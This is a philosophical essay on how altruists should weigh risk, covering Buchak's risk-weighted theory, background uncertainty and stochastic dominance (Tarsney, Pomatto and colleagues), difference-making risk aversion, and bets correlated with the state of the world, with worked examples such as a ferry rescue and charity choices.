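Someone can still be cautious over both small and large stakes for different reasons. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, people care about their final wealth and also about gains and losses relative to what they expected. Their choices depend mainly on these gains and losses when the stakes are modest, and on the diminishing marginal utility of wealth when the stakes are very large. An altruist might likewise hate to give up ten certain rescues and also have a concave valuation that affects their choices only when a large share of total value is at risk.

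## How uncertainty about the rest of the world affects cautious valuations

Rabin's theorem is a problem for altruists whose caution comes from a concave curve, but not for those who follow Buchak and put their caution into the weights. Take the risk function r(p) = p² and an even chance of losing 100 units or gaining 299. If the rest of total value is certain, accepting the bet changes its risk-weighted value by

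−100 + 0.5² × 399 = −0.25

so the agent refuses, although the bet gains 99.5 units on average. The agent needs a prize of more than 300 to accept. As on the ferry, neither smaller stakes nor a larger world would make the agent any less cautious.

All of this assumes that the altruist knows exactly how good the rest of the world is. If the altruist is uncertain about that, and the uncertainty is independent of the bet, the caution over small bets almost disappears.

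### The worse of two draws

For an agent with r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value of an option is the average result of drawing two outcomes from it independently and keeping the worse one. This is because the worse draw reaches a given level only if both draws do, and the chance of that is the square of the chance that one does. In the bet above, the worse draw is a loss three times in four, so the value is −75 + 74.75 = −0.25.

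Now suppose the rest of the world could be thousands of units better or worse. Each draw consists of a state of the world and a result of the bet, and the state of the world almost always determines which draw is worse. The worse draw is therefore almost as likely to contain a win as a loss, and the bet adds nearly its average gain of 99.5 units.

The same result can be derived for any smooth risk function. Let W be the part of total value that the altruist can't affect, P(t) the probability that W is at least t, and g(t) the probability density of W at t. Let x be the gain from a small independent bet, and suppose for now that utility equals total value. A gain of x lifts the worlds just below t over that level, so it raises the chance of reaching t by about x × g(t). Averaging over the bet's results gives

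P(W + x ≥ t) ≈ P(t) + E[x]g(t)

The risk function multiplies this small change by its slope, r′(P(t)). Adding up the changes at every level gives

REU(W + x) − REU(W) ≈ E[x] × ∫ r′(P(t)) g(t) dt = E[x] × [r(1) − r(0)] = E[x]

The integral adds up the whole rise of r, which is 1, because P(t) falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from the worst level to the best. So, to first order, the agent values the bet at its expected gain. If utility is a smooth curve instead of a straight line, the value is the expected gain times a weighted average of the curve's slope. That average is the same for every option, so the agent still ranks options by expected gain.

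Continuing the expansion shows how much caution is left. The risk premium is approximately

½ × Var(x) × ∫ r″(P(t)) g(t)² dt

Like the Arrow-Pratt premium, this premium is proportional to the variance of the bet, Var(x), so it shrinks with the square of the stakes. If r(p) = p² and W is normally distributed, the premium is about 0.28 × Var(x)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of W. Doubling the uncertainty about the rest of the world therefore halves the premium.

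For an agent with r(p) = p² who might lose 100 units, the smallest acceptable prize at even odds changes as follows:

| Standard deviation of the rest of total value | Smallest acceptable prize |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 100 | 189 |
| 1,000 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 100.6 |
| 1 million | 100.006 |

In the ferry example, the same agent preferred the lifeboat however many people were on shore, provided the number was known. Uncertainty about that number can reverse the preference. The helicopter saves half a person more on average, and the premium the agent requires for its extra risk falls below half a person once the standard deviation of the number on shore exceeds about 62. If the people on shore are the rest of the world's population, the crew's uncertainty is far greater than that, so they should send the helicopter.

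This is an odd reason to send it, because the crew would switch to the lifeboat if they learned the exact number of people on shore, whatever the number was. An expected utility maximizer who would prefer the lifeboat for every possible number would also prefer it without knowing the number. Buchak's theory allows these preferences to differ, because the rank of an outcome depends on what else might have happened. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to return to expected utility theory. But under that theory, the smallness of the bet still removes nearly all the caution, for a different reason, unless the utility curve is as steep as the ones Rabin criticizes.

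### A million dollars and the rest of a life

Critics of Buchak's theory have used a similar argument against the Allais paradox, one of the examples that made the theory attractive. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (option A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (option B). Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (option C) to an 11% chance of $1 million (option D). Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, but Buchak's theory allows it, for instance if r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

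These calculations treat winning $1 million as a final outcome, but the winner may still fall ill, lose the money or find happiness. Under expected utility theory, we can replace all these possibilities with their average without changing the option's value, but under Buchak's theory, replacing them with their risk-weighted average can change it. Suppose an option is equally likely to lead to utility 0, 1 or 2. With r(p) = p², it is worth 5/9. If we combine the two lower outcomes into one, using their risk-weighted average of 1/4, the option is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore says that the theory applies to outcomes described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about.

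The critics accordingly add the rest of the person's life to each option. They assume that its utility follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, whichever prize the person wins. This is very little uncertainty. It implies more than 99.9999% confidence that life without the million will turn out worse than life with it is expected to be. Yet it is enough to reverse the preference between A and B:

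| Option | Value if the rest of life is certain | Value if the rest of life is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.012 | −0.079 |

The reversal happens because the rest of life determines which of the two draws is worse mainly when their prizes are the same. If the prizes differ, the draw with the smaller prize is nearly always worse. Two draws from A always have the same prize, but two draws from B do so only about 80% of the time, so uncertainty about the rest of life lowers A's value by 0.113 and B's by only 0.09. Without that uncertainty, A is worth just 0.01 more than B, so B becomes more valuable once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.09.

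A defender of Buchak's theory could choose a different risk function. The critics tried r(p) = pˣ for values of x from 1 to 10. With a standard deviation of 0.2, none produced the usual pair of preferences, because D overtook C before A overtook B. With a standard deviation of 0.19, only values of x between 2.5 and 2.6 work. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but the person must then be almost absurdly confident that bad luck won't leave them worse off by the equivalent of the million, with less than one chance in 10²³ of being wrong. The critics also regard such risk functions as extreme. With x = 3, someone whose utility is linear in dollars would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $699.

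Another defence is that people choosing between A and B see a guaranteed million and don't think about the rest of their lives. That is probably true, but if people may describe outcomes in as little detail as they like, the theory's recommendations will change with the description. The critics add that an agent who has to simplify should use expected utility, because the two theories agree on most choices when outcomes include everything that matters, as Buchak acknowledges.

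The most natural reply is that money provides security, so the rest of a millionaire's life is less uncertain. The critics tried standard deviations of 0.4 for someone who wins nothing, 0.2 for someone with $1 million and 0.1 for someone with $5 million. With r(p) = p², B still ranked above A. Some other combinations produce the usual preferences, but only with strong risk aversion and very little uncertainty for the winners. Even then the explanation seems wrong, since A attracts people because it guarantees the million, not because it protects them from later misfortunes. The critics allow that other risk functions, or more realistic models of a life, might do better.

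These replies help an altruist who cares about total value even less. In the critics' model, $1 million is worth five standard deviations of the uncertainty in the person's life, but the value of rescuing ten passengers is a tiny fraction of the uncertainty about everyone else. A million dollars might also protect its owner and so make their life more predictable, whereas rescuing the passengers doesn't make the rest of the world noticeably more predictable. A crew that evaluates only the ferry is no longer applying its caution to total value.

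### When every valuation must accept the bet

The derivation for risk-weighted valuations assumes Buchak's theory with a smooth risk function. A stronger result holds under some conditions, where enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can make accepting a favourable bet stochastically dominate declining it. Anyone who respects dominance must then accept the bet, whether they use expected utility, Buchak's theory or something else.

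Tarsney illustrates this with the Basic Gamble, which has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If the value of the rest of the world is certain, neither taking the gamble nor doing nothing dominates the other.

Suppose instead that the rest of total value is uncertain, and consider any level t. If the gamble succeeds, it lifts total value to t or above in the worlds that would otherwise have fallen short by up to two units. If it fails, it pulls total value below t in the worlds that would otherwise have reached t with less than one unit to spare. Each result has a probability of one half, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching t if

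½ × P(t − 2 ≤ W < t) > ½ × P(t ≤ W < t + 1)

If this holds at every level, the gamble dominates. The interval on the left is twice as wide as the one on the right, so the gamble passes the test unless the probability density rises steeply between them. With a single-peaked distribution, a steep rise can occur only below the peak, where better worlds are more likely than worse ones. The gamble dominates if the density never changes by more than a factor of two over any three units.

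Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem generalizes this reasoning to any two options. For each level of gain, subtract the second option's probability of reaching that level from the first option's. Plot the differences, and compare the area where the first option is ahead with the area where it is behind. The first area minus the second equals the first option's advantage in expected value. The theorem says that the first option dominates if

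(area where it is ahead) ÷ (area where it is behind) > the largest ratio between the background densities at two points no further apart than the best and worst possible gains

For the Basic Gamble, the areas are 1 and ½ and the possible gains span three units, so the theorem again gives the factor-of-two condition. For the helicopter against the lifeboat, the areas are 5.5 and 5, so the density must change by less than a factor of 1.1 over 21 units. This condition is stricter because the helicopter is only slightly better on average.

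Spreading the background out makes its density change more slowly. If its tails are thick enough, the ratio on the right approaches 1 as the spread increases, and any option with a higher expected value eventually dominates. Tarsney gives an example using a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially, with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. A gamble that causes one death with probability ½ and saves two lives with probability p has positive expected value if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226. So even with this modest uncertainty, someone who accepts dominance can refuse the gamble out of caution, despite its positive expected value, only if p is in the narrow range between these two values.

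Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discovered the same phenomenon independently. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018), they prove that whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, adding a suitable independent background to both makes the first stochastically dominate the second. They also show that for any finite list of gambles with different expected values and finite moments, a single background can do this for every pair. They compare this to the Arrow-Pratt approximation, in which agents become nearly risk-neutral because the bets are small. In their result, the bets stay the same size while the background grows, and the result applies to many theories besides expected utility.

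The background is mostly a normal distribution, with a small chance of additional noise that has much thicker tails. This noise is essential because the theorem needs thick tails. For an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $12, a background with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough, and it has a 1% chance of including the extra noise.

Caution can still decide between options with the same expected value. If their variances differ, suitable background uncertainty makes the less variable option second-order stochastically dominant, which means that every risk-averse expected utility maximizer prefers it or is indifferent.

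Pomatto and colleagues also show that expected value is the only rule that gives every gamble with finite moments a value, never values a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values, and values a certain dollar at one dollar. So an altruist who respects dominance can't value independent projects cautiously one by one and then add up the values.

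### How much uncertainty is enough?

In Pomatto and colleagues' theorem, the background can be chosen to suit the gambles. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, by the same three economists and Xiaosheng Mu, gives a condition that covers every background whose lower tail is thick enough for the bet. The condition depends on how the riskiness of the bet compares with the exponential size of the background.

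The riskiness R(X) of a bet X comes from an imaginary expected utility maximizer whose absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. The more cautious this agent is, the fewer bets they accept. If they are indifferent to X when their absolute risk aversion is A, the riskiness of X is 1/A. It is the positive number R that solves

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1

An even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 has a riskiness of about $110. This is far more than the possible loss because even a slightly cautious agent rejects a bet with such a small advantage. The Basic Gamble is much more favourable relative to its stakes, so its riskiness is only about 2.1 lives.

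The exponential size S(W) of a background measures how gradually its density g rises from the worst outcomes towards the more likely ones:

S(W) = 1 ÷ (the largest value of g′(a)/g(a))

For example, if the density rises by at most 1% per dollar, the exponential size is at least about $100. A Laplace distribution's exponential size is its standard deviation divided by √2.

The theorem says that accepting a bounded bet with a positive expected value is stochastically dominant if

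R(X) ≤ S(W)

The proof restates dominance in terms of risk aversion. Let G(a) be the probability that the background is at most a, and define a test utility function as −G(−a). The bet is dominant exactly when an expected utility maximizer with this utility function would accept it at every starting level. This agent's absolute risk aversion never exceeds 1/S(W). If R(X) is at most S(W), an agent with constant absolute risk aversion of 1/S(W) accepts the bet, so the agent with the test utility function, who is no more risk-averse, accepts it too.

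The 2021 version of the paper already gave this condition. The 2024 revision emphasizes that it is tight, meaning that if a background's exponential size is less than s, then accepting is not dominant for some favourable bet with riskiness up to s. The logistic distribution is bell-shaped with exponential tails. The revised table gives the following standard deviations.

| Even-odds bet | Sufficient standard deviation, Laplace background | Sufficient standard deviation, logistic background |
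|---|---|---|
| Lose $10 or gain $11 | $156 | $200 |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | $1,557 | $1,997 |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,100 | $15,568 | $19,967 |

These are small amounts by the standards of ordinary financial risk. The paper's example is an investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund, whose wealth has a standard deviation of about $1,000 after a day and $15,000 after a year. This supports the view that narrow framing explains people's caution over small bets.

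The top row of the table also describes the choice on the ferry, with lives in place of dollars. If uncertainty about the rest of total value has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least 156 lives, every valuation that respects dominance favours the helicopter. Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem gives a threshold of about 312 lives, because its condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

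The ferry is an easy case because the lifeboat's result is certain. When both options are risky, a higher expected value guarantees dominance only if the background has thick enough tails on both sides. If only the lower tail is thick, the better option must meet a stronger condition. It does so, for example, if it replaces each result of the worse option with a gamble that has a higher average.

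### Thin tails and worst cases

A normal distribution doesn't meet the theorem's condition, however wide it is. Its density falls at an ever faster proportional rate further below the mean, so its exponential size is zero. With a normal background, accepting any bet that might lose something raises the chance of some extremely bad totals.

But those totals can be extremely unlikely. With a normal background whose standard deviation is 2,000, the bet with a riskiness of 110 raises the chance of falling below a given level only when that level is at least about 18 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of an outcome that bad is less than one in 10⁷⁰. A failure of dominance therefore doesn't mean that a plausible cautious agent would refuse the bet. The derivation for risk-weighted valuations works with a normal background, and the agent with r(p) = p² accepts this bet at standard deviations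 far below 2,000.

Some agents refuse the even chance of losing 10 lives or gaining 11, whatever the spread of a normal background. Suppose an agent values each additional life about 1% less than the one before, at every level. This agent has constant absolute risk aversion, so an independent background never affects their choices. They refuse that bet, but they also refuse an even chance of losing 70 lives or gaining any number at all. Rabin's objection therefore applies to exactly the kind of expected utility maximizer who stays cautious whatever the spread of a normal background.

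*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* points out that if a thick-tailed background satisfies the dominance theorem's condition for a bet this agent refuses, their expected utility is minus infinity whether or not they accept, so they can't use expected utility to compare the options. The theorem still supports accepting the bet, but it doesn't show that their original reason for refusing was mistaken.

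A background with a worst possible value creates a similar problem. If accepting a bet could make that worst case slightly worse, the bet can't be dominant. An agent who ranks options only by their worst possible outcome will refuse the bet, even if it is excellent and the chance of reaching the worst case is negligible. The paper calls this refusal implausible.

For money, the paper avoids both problems by assuming a floor on a person's wealth, which bankruptcy laws and other protections can provide. The shape of the distribution below the floor then doesn't matter. With a floor of $0 and average wealth of $100,000, a normally distributed background with a standard deviation of about $3,318 makes the bet to lose $10 or gain $11 dominant. A floor is harder to justify for total value, because an altruist would have to think that once the world is bad enough, further suffering makes it no worse.

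Tarsney argues instead that uncertainty about total value has thick tails. Someone who denies this must become ever more confident, as the totals become more extreme, that one total is much more likely than another only one unit away, and nobody has evidence for such fine distinctions. Tarsney also argues that uncertainty about the size of the universe has thick tails. And someone who isn't sure which distribution is correct should average the candidates, and the candidate with the thickest tails eventually dominates the tails of that average.

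The last argument is persuasive about the far tails, but the amount of background uncertainty may still be too small for a particular bet. If there is only a tiny chance that the thick-tailed distribution is correct, the density may fall steeply before reaching the far tails, where that distribution dominates.

Whether the bet is independent of the rest of the world matters even more. Suppose the bet with an even chance of losing 100 units or gaining 299 pays off exactly when the rest of the world does better than its median. The worse of two draws then includes a loss three times in four, however uncertain the world is, so an agent with r(p) = p² again values the bet at −0.25 and refuses it. The bet and the world can be connected in this way without either affecting the other. For example, an altruist who is unsure how much animal suffering matters is unsure both how valuable it is to help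 animals and how good the world already is.

### Where dominance gives out

Agents don't have to accept every bet with a higher expected value, even when the background is independent and thick-tailed. A bet that pays off with probability p can't raise the chance of reaching any level of total value by more than p, however large the prize. If giving up the safer option lowers the chance of reaching some level by more than p, the bet can't stochastically dominate the safer option. This is the idea behind Tarsney's Lower Bound Theorem.

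In the theorem's general form, one option can dominate another only if its largest probability advantage at any level of gain exceeds the largest of its disadvantages once these are averaged over the background. Suppose we make a prize a thousand times larger and its probability a thousand times smaller. The prize contributes as much to expected value as before, but the probability advantage is a thousand times smaller. If we keep doing this without changing the possible loss, the bet eventually stops being dominant.

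Tarsney's example uses the same Laplace background but raises the prize from two lives to 2,000. The gamble still causes one death with probability ½. Its expected value is positive if the chance of winning is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only if that chance is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. With a prize of two lives, the two thresholds differed by less than 1%.

An agent might have to choose between saving one life for certain and taking a very small chance of an enormous gain. For the gamble to dominate, that chance must be at least roughly one divided by the width of the narrowest range that holds half of the background's probability. If that range is a billion lives wide, the threshold is around one in a billion. Making an already enormous prize larger barely changes the threshold. Below it, agents who respect dominance can choose differently, depending on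 their attitudes to risk.

In the original paper, Tarsney proposed that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. This rule would make many ordinary decisions nearly risk-neutral while allowing people to refuse gambles with tiny enough chances of success. Tarsney responds to the worry that the rule would still require some bets that look like extreme long shots by saying that dominance has stronger support than intuitions about such bets.

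Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a related but more developed view, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes towards tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes but rules out both always giving them unlimited weight and never doing so. Tarsney also places constraints on plans, because a series of choices can have a dominated result even if no single choice is dominated.

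The practical conclusion is close to the earlier one. If total value is the impartial sum of the value in every life, even the welfare of past people and animals, which no present choice can affect, makes that total very uncertain. In many real decisions, this uncertainty makes the option with the higher expected value dominant. Tarsney therefore concludes that any reasonable decision theory must very often rank options by expected value, sometimes even when the relevant probabilities seem small, though people remain free to differ in sufficiently extreme cases.

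## Caring about the difference one makes oneself

The dominance results apply to anyone who ranks options by how good the world turns out. But an altruist may care instead about how much good they do themselves. Suppose they apply the square-root valuation to their own contribution and can either add one unit for certain or take an even chance of adding a larger prize. The certain unit scores 1 and the gamble scores half the square root of the prize, so the gamble is better only if the prize is more than 4 units. In the billion-unit example, an altruist with a logarithmic valuation of total value needed a prize of barely more than 2. Making the rest of the world larger or more uncertain doesn't change the threshold of 4, because the calculation includes only the altruist's own contribution.

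In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. They measure the difference someone makes by comparing the outcome of an option with the outcome of doing nothing, regardless of who does the physical work. In one of their examples, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah, a better rescuer, can. She may pull the child out, but the child would have been at least as safe if she had stayed on the bank.

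Someone who maximizes the expected difference they make chooses as a risk-neutral altruist would. The expected difference is the expected total value minus the expected value of doing nothing, and the amount subtracted is the same for every option. Caring about the difference they make, rather than total value, changes their choices only if they are risk-averse about that difference.

### Two ways to give away $1,000

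Mustafa has $1,000 to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms, or both. He thinks the malaria charity is slightly better on average, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Suppose these chances are independent, and that the whole sum would do 22 units of good at the malaria charity or 20 at the worms charity if the charity's programme works. Giving everything to the malaria charity does 11 units of good on average, and splitting the money equally does 10.5. But splitting cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. Under the square-root valuation of Mustafa's own contribution, the split is worth 2.77 and the single gift 2.35, so he splits.

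Caution about total value doesn't support the split. Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem implies that the single gift stochastically dominates the split if the value of the rest of the world is independent of both programmes and has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least about 171 units.

Evie, the second donor, believes that preventing human extinction does far more expected good than anything else she could fund. But she puts the chance that her $1,000 would determine whether humanity survives at perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she is tempted to give to global health. Her choice is easier to reconcile with dominance, since a bet so unlikely to succeed will rarely dominate a safer one. But her reason still concerns her own contribution, because the tiny probability is the chance that her money matters, and the chance of extinction itself may be much larger.

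Greaves and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that many donors share these preferences. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo found that risk aversion was the least popular of three attitudes to risk among 201 people judging life-and-death gambles.

### Swap and sweeten

A simpler case, which Greaves and colleagues call Swap and sweeten, shows what is wrong with this kind of caution if the aim is to make the world better. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and the agent can do nothing or choose A, B or C. The bonus x is positive.

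| Option | Total value if heads | Total value if tails | Agent's difference if heads | Agent's difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A and C each offer an even chance of a total of 10 or 20. They differ only in which side of the coin brings which total, and that shouldn't matter to someone who cares about the total. B is the same as C except for the bonus on tails. So B is better than C, C is as good as A, and B stochastically dominates A.

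An agent who is cautious about their own difference can still prefer A, which is certain to add 10. With the square-root valuation, A scores √10 and B scores ½√(20 + x). A therefore wins whenever

√(20 + x) < 2√10, which means x < 20

(In a footnote, Greaves and colleagues give the limit as 2.5, which doesn't fit their table.) Valuing the difference with the risk weighting r(p) = p² gives the same limit, since A is then worth 10 and B is worth (20 + x)/4.

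This is a large sacrifice. If x is 15, B offers an even chance of a total of 10 or 35, while A offers an even chance of 10 or 20. By choosing A, the agent gives up 7.5 units on average without improving the worst outcome. The agent rejects B because it achieves nothing if the coin lands heads, but in that case the world is already as good as A would make it on tails.

### Rio and Renzo

Caring about the difference one makes oneself can also lead a group to a worse outcome. Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives. The safe option saves two people for certain but causes a harm as bad as losing x lives. The risky option saves four people or nobody, depending on a coin toss. The same toss decides both men's results in opposite ways, so if both take the risky option, one saves four people and the other saves nobody.

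If each man values his own contribution by its square root, the safe option is worth √(2 − x) to him and the risky one ½√4 = 1. Each therefore chooses the safe option whenever x is below 1, whatever the other does. If x is 0.9, their two safe choices together do as much good as saving 2.2 lives, whereas two risky choices would have saved four for certain.

Caution about the total would have helped Renzo and Rio here. If Renzo takes the risky option, Rio can guarantee a total of four by taking it too, whereas playing safe would leave the total at either 1.1 or 5.1. Someone who values the total by its square root would prefer the guaranteed four.

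Altruists who care only about the total can also get a bad result, for example because they guess wrong about what others will do. Greaves and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of failure, in which the agents agree on the probabilities, yet every stable combination of choices (one where nobody wants to change their own choice while the others keep theirs) is certain to be worse than some other combination. This can't happen to expected utility maximizers who share one valuation of the total, because the combination with the highest expected utility is always stable.

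Greaves and colleagues accept that their argument from collective failure isn't conclusive, since another of their examples shows that such failure can also happen to people who are cautious about the total to different degrees. But they see a difference between the cases. People with different degrees of caution could agree on a single degree. Rio and Renzo could escape by caring about the difference they make together, but then it is hard to see why the group should include only the two of them.

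Dislike of unknown probabilities can cause the same failure. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba bets on black and Rochana bets on red, and each chooses which urn to bet on. A winning bet saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. Each of them may prefer the first urn because its odds are known. But if both choose the second, exactly one of them wins, and more people live than if both had chosen the first. Unlike difference-making risk aversion, this attitude needn't violate stochastic dominance.

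### Meaning and responsibility

These cases show that difference-making risk aversion isn't pure benevolence, but someone might have other reasons for it. Greaves and colleagues suggest that many people want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who has saved children from malaria has done something significant, while one who funded work against a catastrophe that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this desire understandable, but they object that such donors usually find meaning in being benevolent, and it seems incoherent to pursue that meaning by acting against benevolence.

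This diagnosis has a little experimental support. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes found that, when shown a single charity, purely altruistic donors were more inclined to support a long shot than donors who give for the warm glow. But pure altruism didn't predict how people chose between a reliable charity and a long shot, which is the comparison Mustafa and Evie's critics care about.

Moral theories that allow agent-relative reasons, which give different people different aims, offer another defence. In Bernard Williams's example, a traveller can save the rest of a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Many philosophers think he has a strong reason not to shoot, even if he ultimately should. But this reason is not supposed to come from benevolence. Cautious donors usually are trying to be benevolent, so to use this defence they would have to give a different account of what they are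 doing.

Hayley Clatterbuck offers a fuller defence in a 2024 post for the Worldview Investigation Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Clatterbuck suggests that being cautious about the difference one makes oneself could be a practical strategy for making the whole world better, because we know much more about what a donation does than about how good the whole world is. In the same way, parents look after their own children partly because they know what those children need. Clatterbuck thinks this strategy works "not always, maybe not very often", and also looks for ways to avoid dominated choices.

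Swap and sweeten depends on its numbers. If doing nothing led to a total of 9 on heads instead of 10, B could result in a total of 9, which is lower than any total possible under A, so B would no longer dominate. Clatterbuck proposes that when the rest of the world is independent of the options, an option with a better worst case cannot be dominated. But with a thick-tailed background, the helicopter could dominate the lifeboat even though the helicopter's worst case is worse.

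Clatterbuck also doubts that caring about the difference one makes oneself is always self-regarding. Imagine that Jane, a major philanthropist, moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to helping farmed insects, although she thinks there is only a 1% chance that they can feel anything. Someone might object that Jane is almost certainly wasting the money, without caring whether her life is meaningful. This is a good reply to the charge of vanity. But Clatterbuck suggests that the relevant difference might be the one a whole moral community makes. In that case, one donor's contribution is again small compared with the total, and Clatterbuck accepts that this leaves more room for risky bets.

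Another possibility is that actually causing good matters more than making it likely. We blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, so perhaps we should give extra credit for good results. A commenter on the post objects that this would seem to justify pushing a paramedic aside to save the patient oneself, less competently. Clatterbuck calls this a very difficult objection and suggests that it may be valuable for someone to make a difference, regardless of who does.

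Finally, improvement itself might be valuable. Many people think a life that starts badly and ends happily is better than one with the same total happiness in the opposite order. But if the same is true of the world, its improvement is part of its total value, and one altruist's effect on that total is still tiny.

### Repairing the view

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to the attitude but finds the standard version unattractive because it treats doing nothing as special. Almost any action changes which distant accidents happen. Suppose an action leaves the chance of a tornado at 50% but changes the circumstances in which one strikes. Compared with doing nothing, the agent might prevent a tornado or cause one, so a cautious agent does nothing, even though a tornado is equally likely either way. The view also discourages arguing with other people. If another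 funder's risky project might do enormous good, talking the funder out of it could prevent that good, and the cautious agent counts the loss as harm they have done.

One repair is to replace the concave curve with an S-shaped one, which discounts large losses as well as large gains. This makes the agent less afraid of backfiring, but it doesn't solve Swap and sweeten. With the arctangent function, one of St Jules's examples, A scores about 1.47 and B can never score more than 0.79, so the agent prefers A no matter how large the bonus is.

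A second repair sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and 10 + x, so B ranks higher. Sorting respects dominance, but St Jules concedes that it also makes the welfare of unaffected beings matter and loses some of the appeal of difference-making.

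It also brings back the smallness argument. When a small bet is independent of a smooth background that is much wider than the bet, it shifts the sorted totals by about its expected gain at almost every rank. Someone who is cautious about the sorted differences will therefore rank small bets almost exactly by expected value.

Other repairs use a random choice among the options as the baseline instead of doing nothing, or let each option serve as the baseline in turn. St Jules accepts that under these rules, whether one option beats another can depend on whether a third is available. These rules can also favour long shots, and some support risky bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does. If the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, and the long shot is the baseline, then the certain rescue has a one-in-a-million chance of saving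 999,999 fewer lives. A cautious agent gives that chance extra weight.

### Caution on behalf of others

People can reject the first premise without caring about their own role. Buchak argues that when we choose for others and don't know their attitudes to risk, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues that respecting those attitudes supports adding up each person's risk-weighted prospects instead of risk-weighting the total.

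In the ferry case, suppose everyone knows which ten passengers the lifeboat would reach. With r(p) = p², the passengers' prospects add up to 10 for the lifeboat and 5.25 for the helicopter, the same values as before. The number of people on shore doesn't matter, because each passenger's stake is their own life. If nobody knows whom the lifeboat would reach, its score falls to 21 × (10/21)² ≈ 4.8, and the helicopter scores higher under the same principle.

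Mogensen points out that this principle can rank one option above another even when both are certain to produce equally good outcomes, so it is incompatible with judging options only by their results. It also gives no guidance when a choice affects who will exist, since a person who exists in only some outcomes has no overall prospect to weigh. The principle is therefore hard to apply to decisions about the distant future.

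The smallness argument is therefore meant for people who care impartially about how the world goes. Those people can still be very cautious if they have enough influence. The altruist in the billion-unit example didn't care who produced the gains, but still turned down the gamble once a large enough share of total value was at stake. Greaves and colleagues' objections apply to donors who want to be sure they have helped, but don't give a large actor any reason to ignore the risk its choices pose to everyone else.

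## When many small altruists make the same bet

An altruist who cares only about total value, and can change it only slightly, may still have good reason to refuse a favourable bet if it tends to lose in worlds that are already going badly. The smallness argument's independence premise excludes such bets, but they are common, because donors own shares in the same markets and often in the same companies.

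### A term that keeps pace with the stakes

Let W again be total value without the bet, which is now uncertain, and let X be the bet's result. If the bet is small, its result changes utility by about u′(W)X, the slope of the valuation curve in that world times the gain or loss. The average of this over all worlds is

E[u′(W)X] = E[u′(W)] × E[X] + Cov(u′(W), X)

The first term ranks bets by expected value. The second is the covariance between the bet's payoff and the slope of the curve. A concave curve is steepest in the worst worlds, so the covariance is negative for a bet that tends to lose in those worlds. It is zero for an independent bet.

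Making the bet smaller doesn't remove the covariance term. The risk premium on an independent bet shrinks with the square of the stakes, but the covariance term shrinks only in proportion to the stakes, as the expected gain does. If the covariance term outweighs the expected gain at one small scale, it does so at every smaller scale.

Suppose W is equally likely to be 50 or 150, and the valuation is logarithmic. The slope is then 1/50 = 0.02 in the bad world and 1/150 ≈ 0.0067 in the good one. A bet that gains 1.2 or loses 1 at even odds adds 0.1 units on average. If it wins only in the good world, its first-order value is

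½ × 0.02 × (−1) + ½ × 0.0067 × 1.2 ≈ −0.006

The altruist refuses it, and would refuse it at a millionth of the size. The result depends entirely on when the bet pays:

| When the bet wins | Average gain | First-order value | Equivalent certain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the good world | 0.1 | −0.006 | −0.45 |
| Independently of the world | 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.1 |
| In the bad world | 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.65 |

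A unit counts three times as much in the bad world, so this altruist chooses like a risk-neutral person who thinks the bad world has a 75% chance. If a bet wins in the good world, they need a prize of more than 3 units to risk 1. If it wins in the bad world instead, they will risk 1 unit for a prize of only 0.4, even though they lose on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

Even an imperfect connection can be enough to make the altruist refuse. The altruist refuses if the bet wins 60% of the time in the good world and 40% of the time in the bad one.

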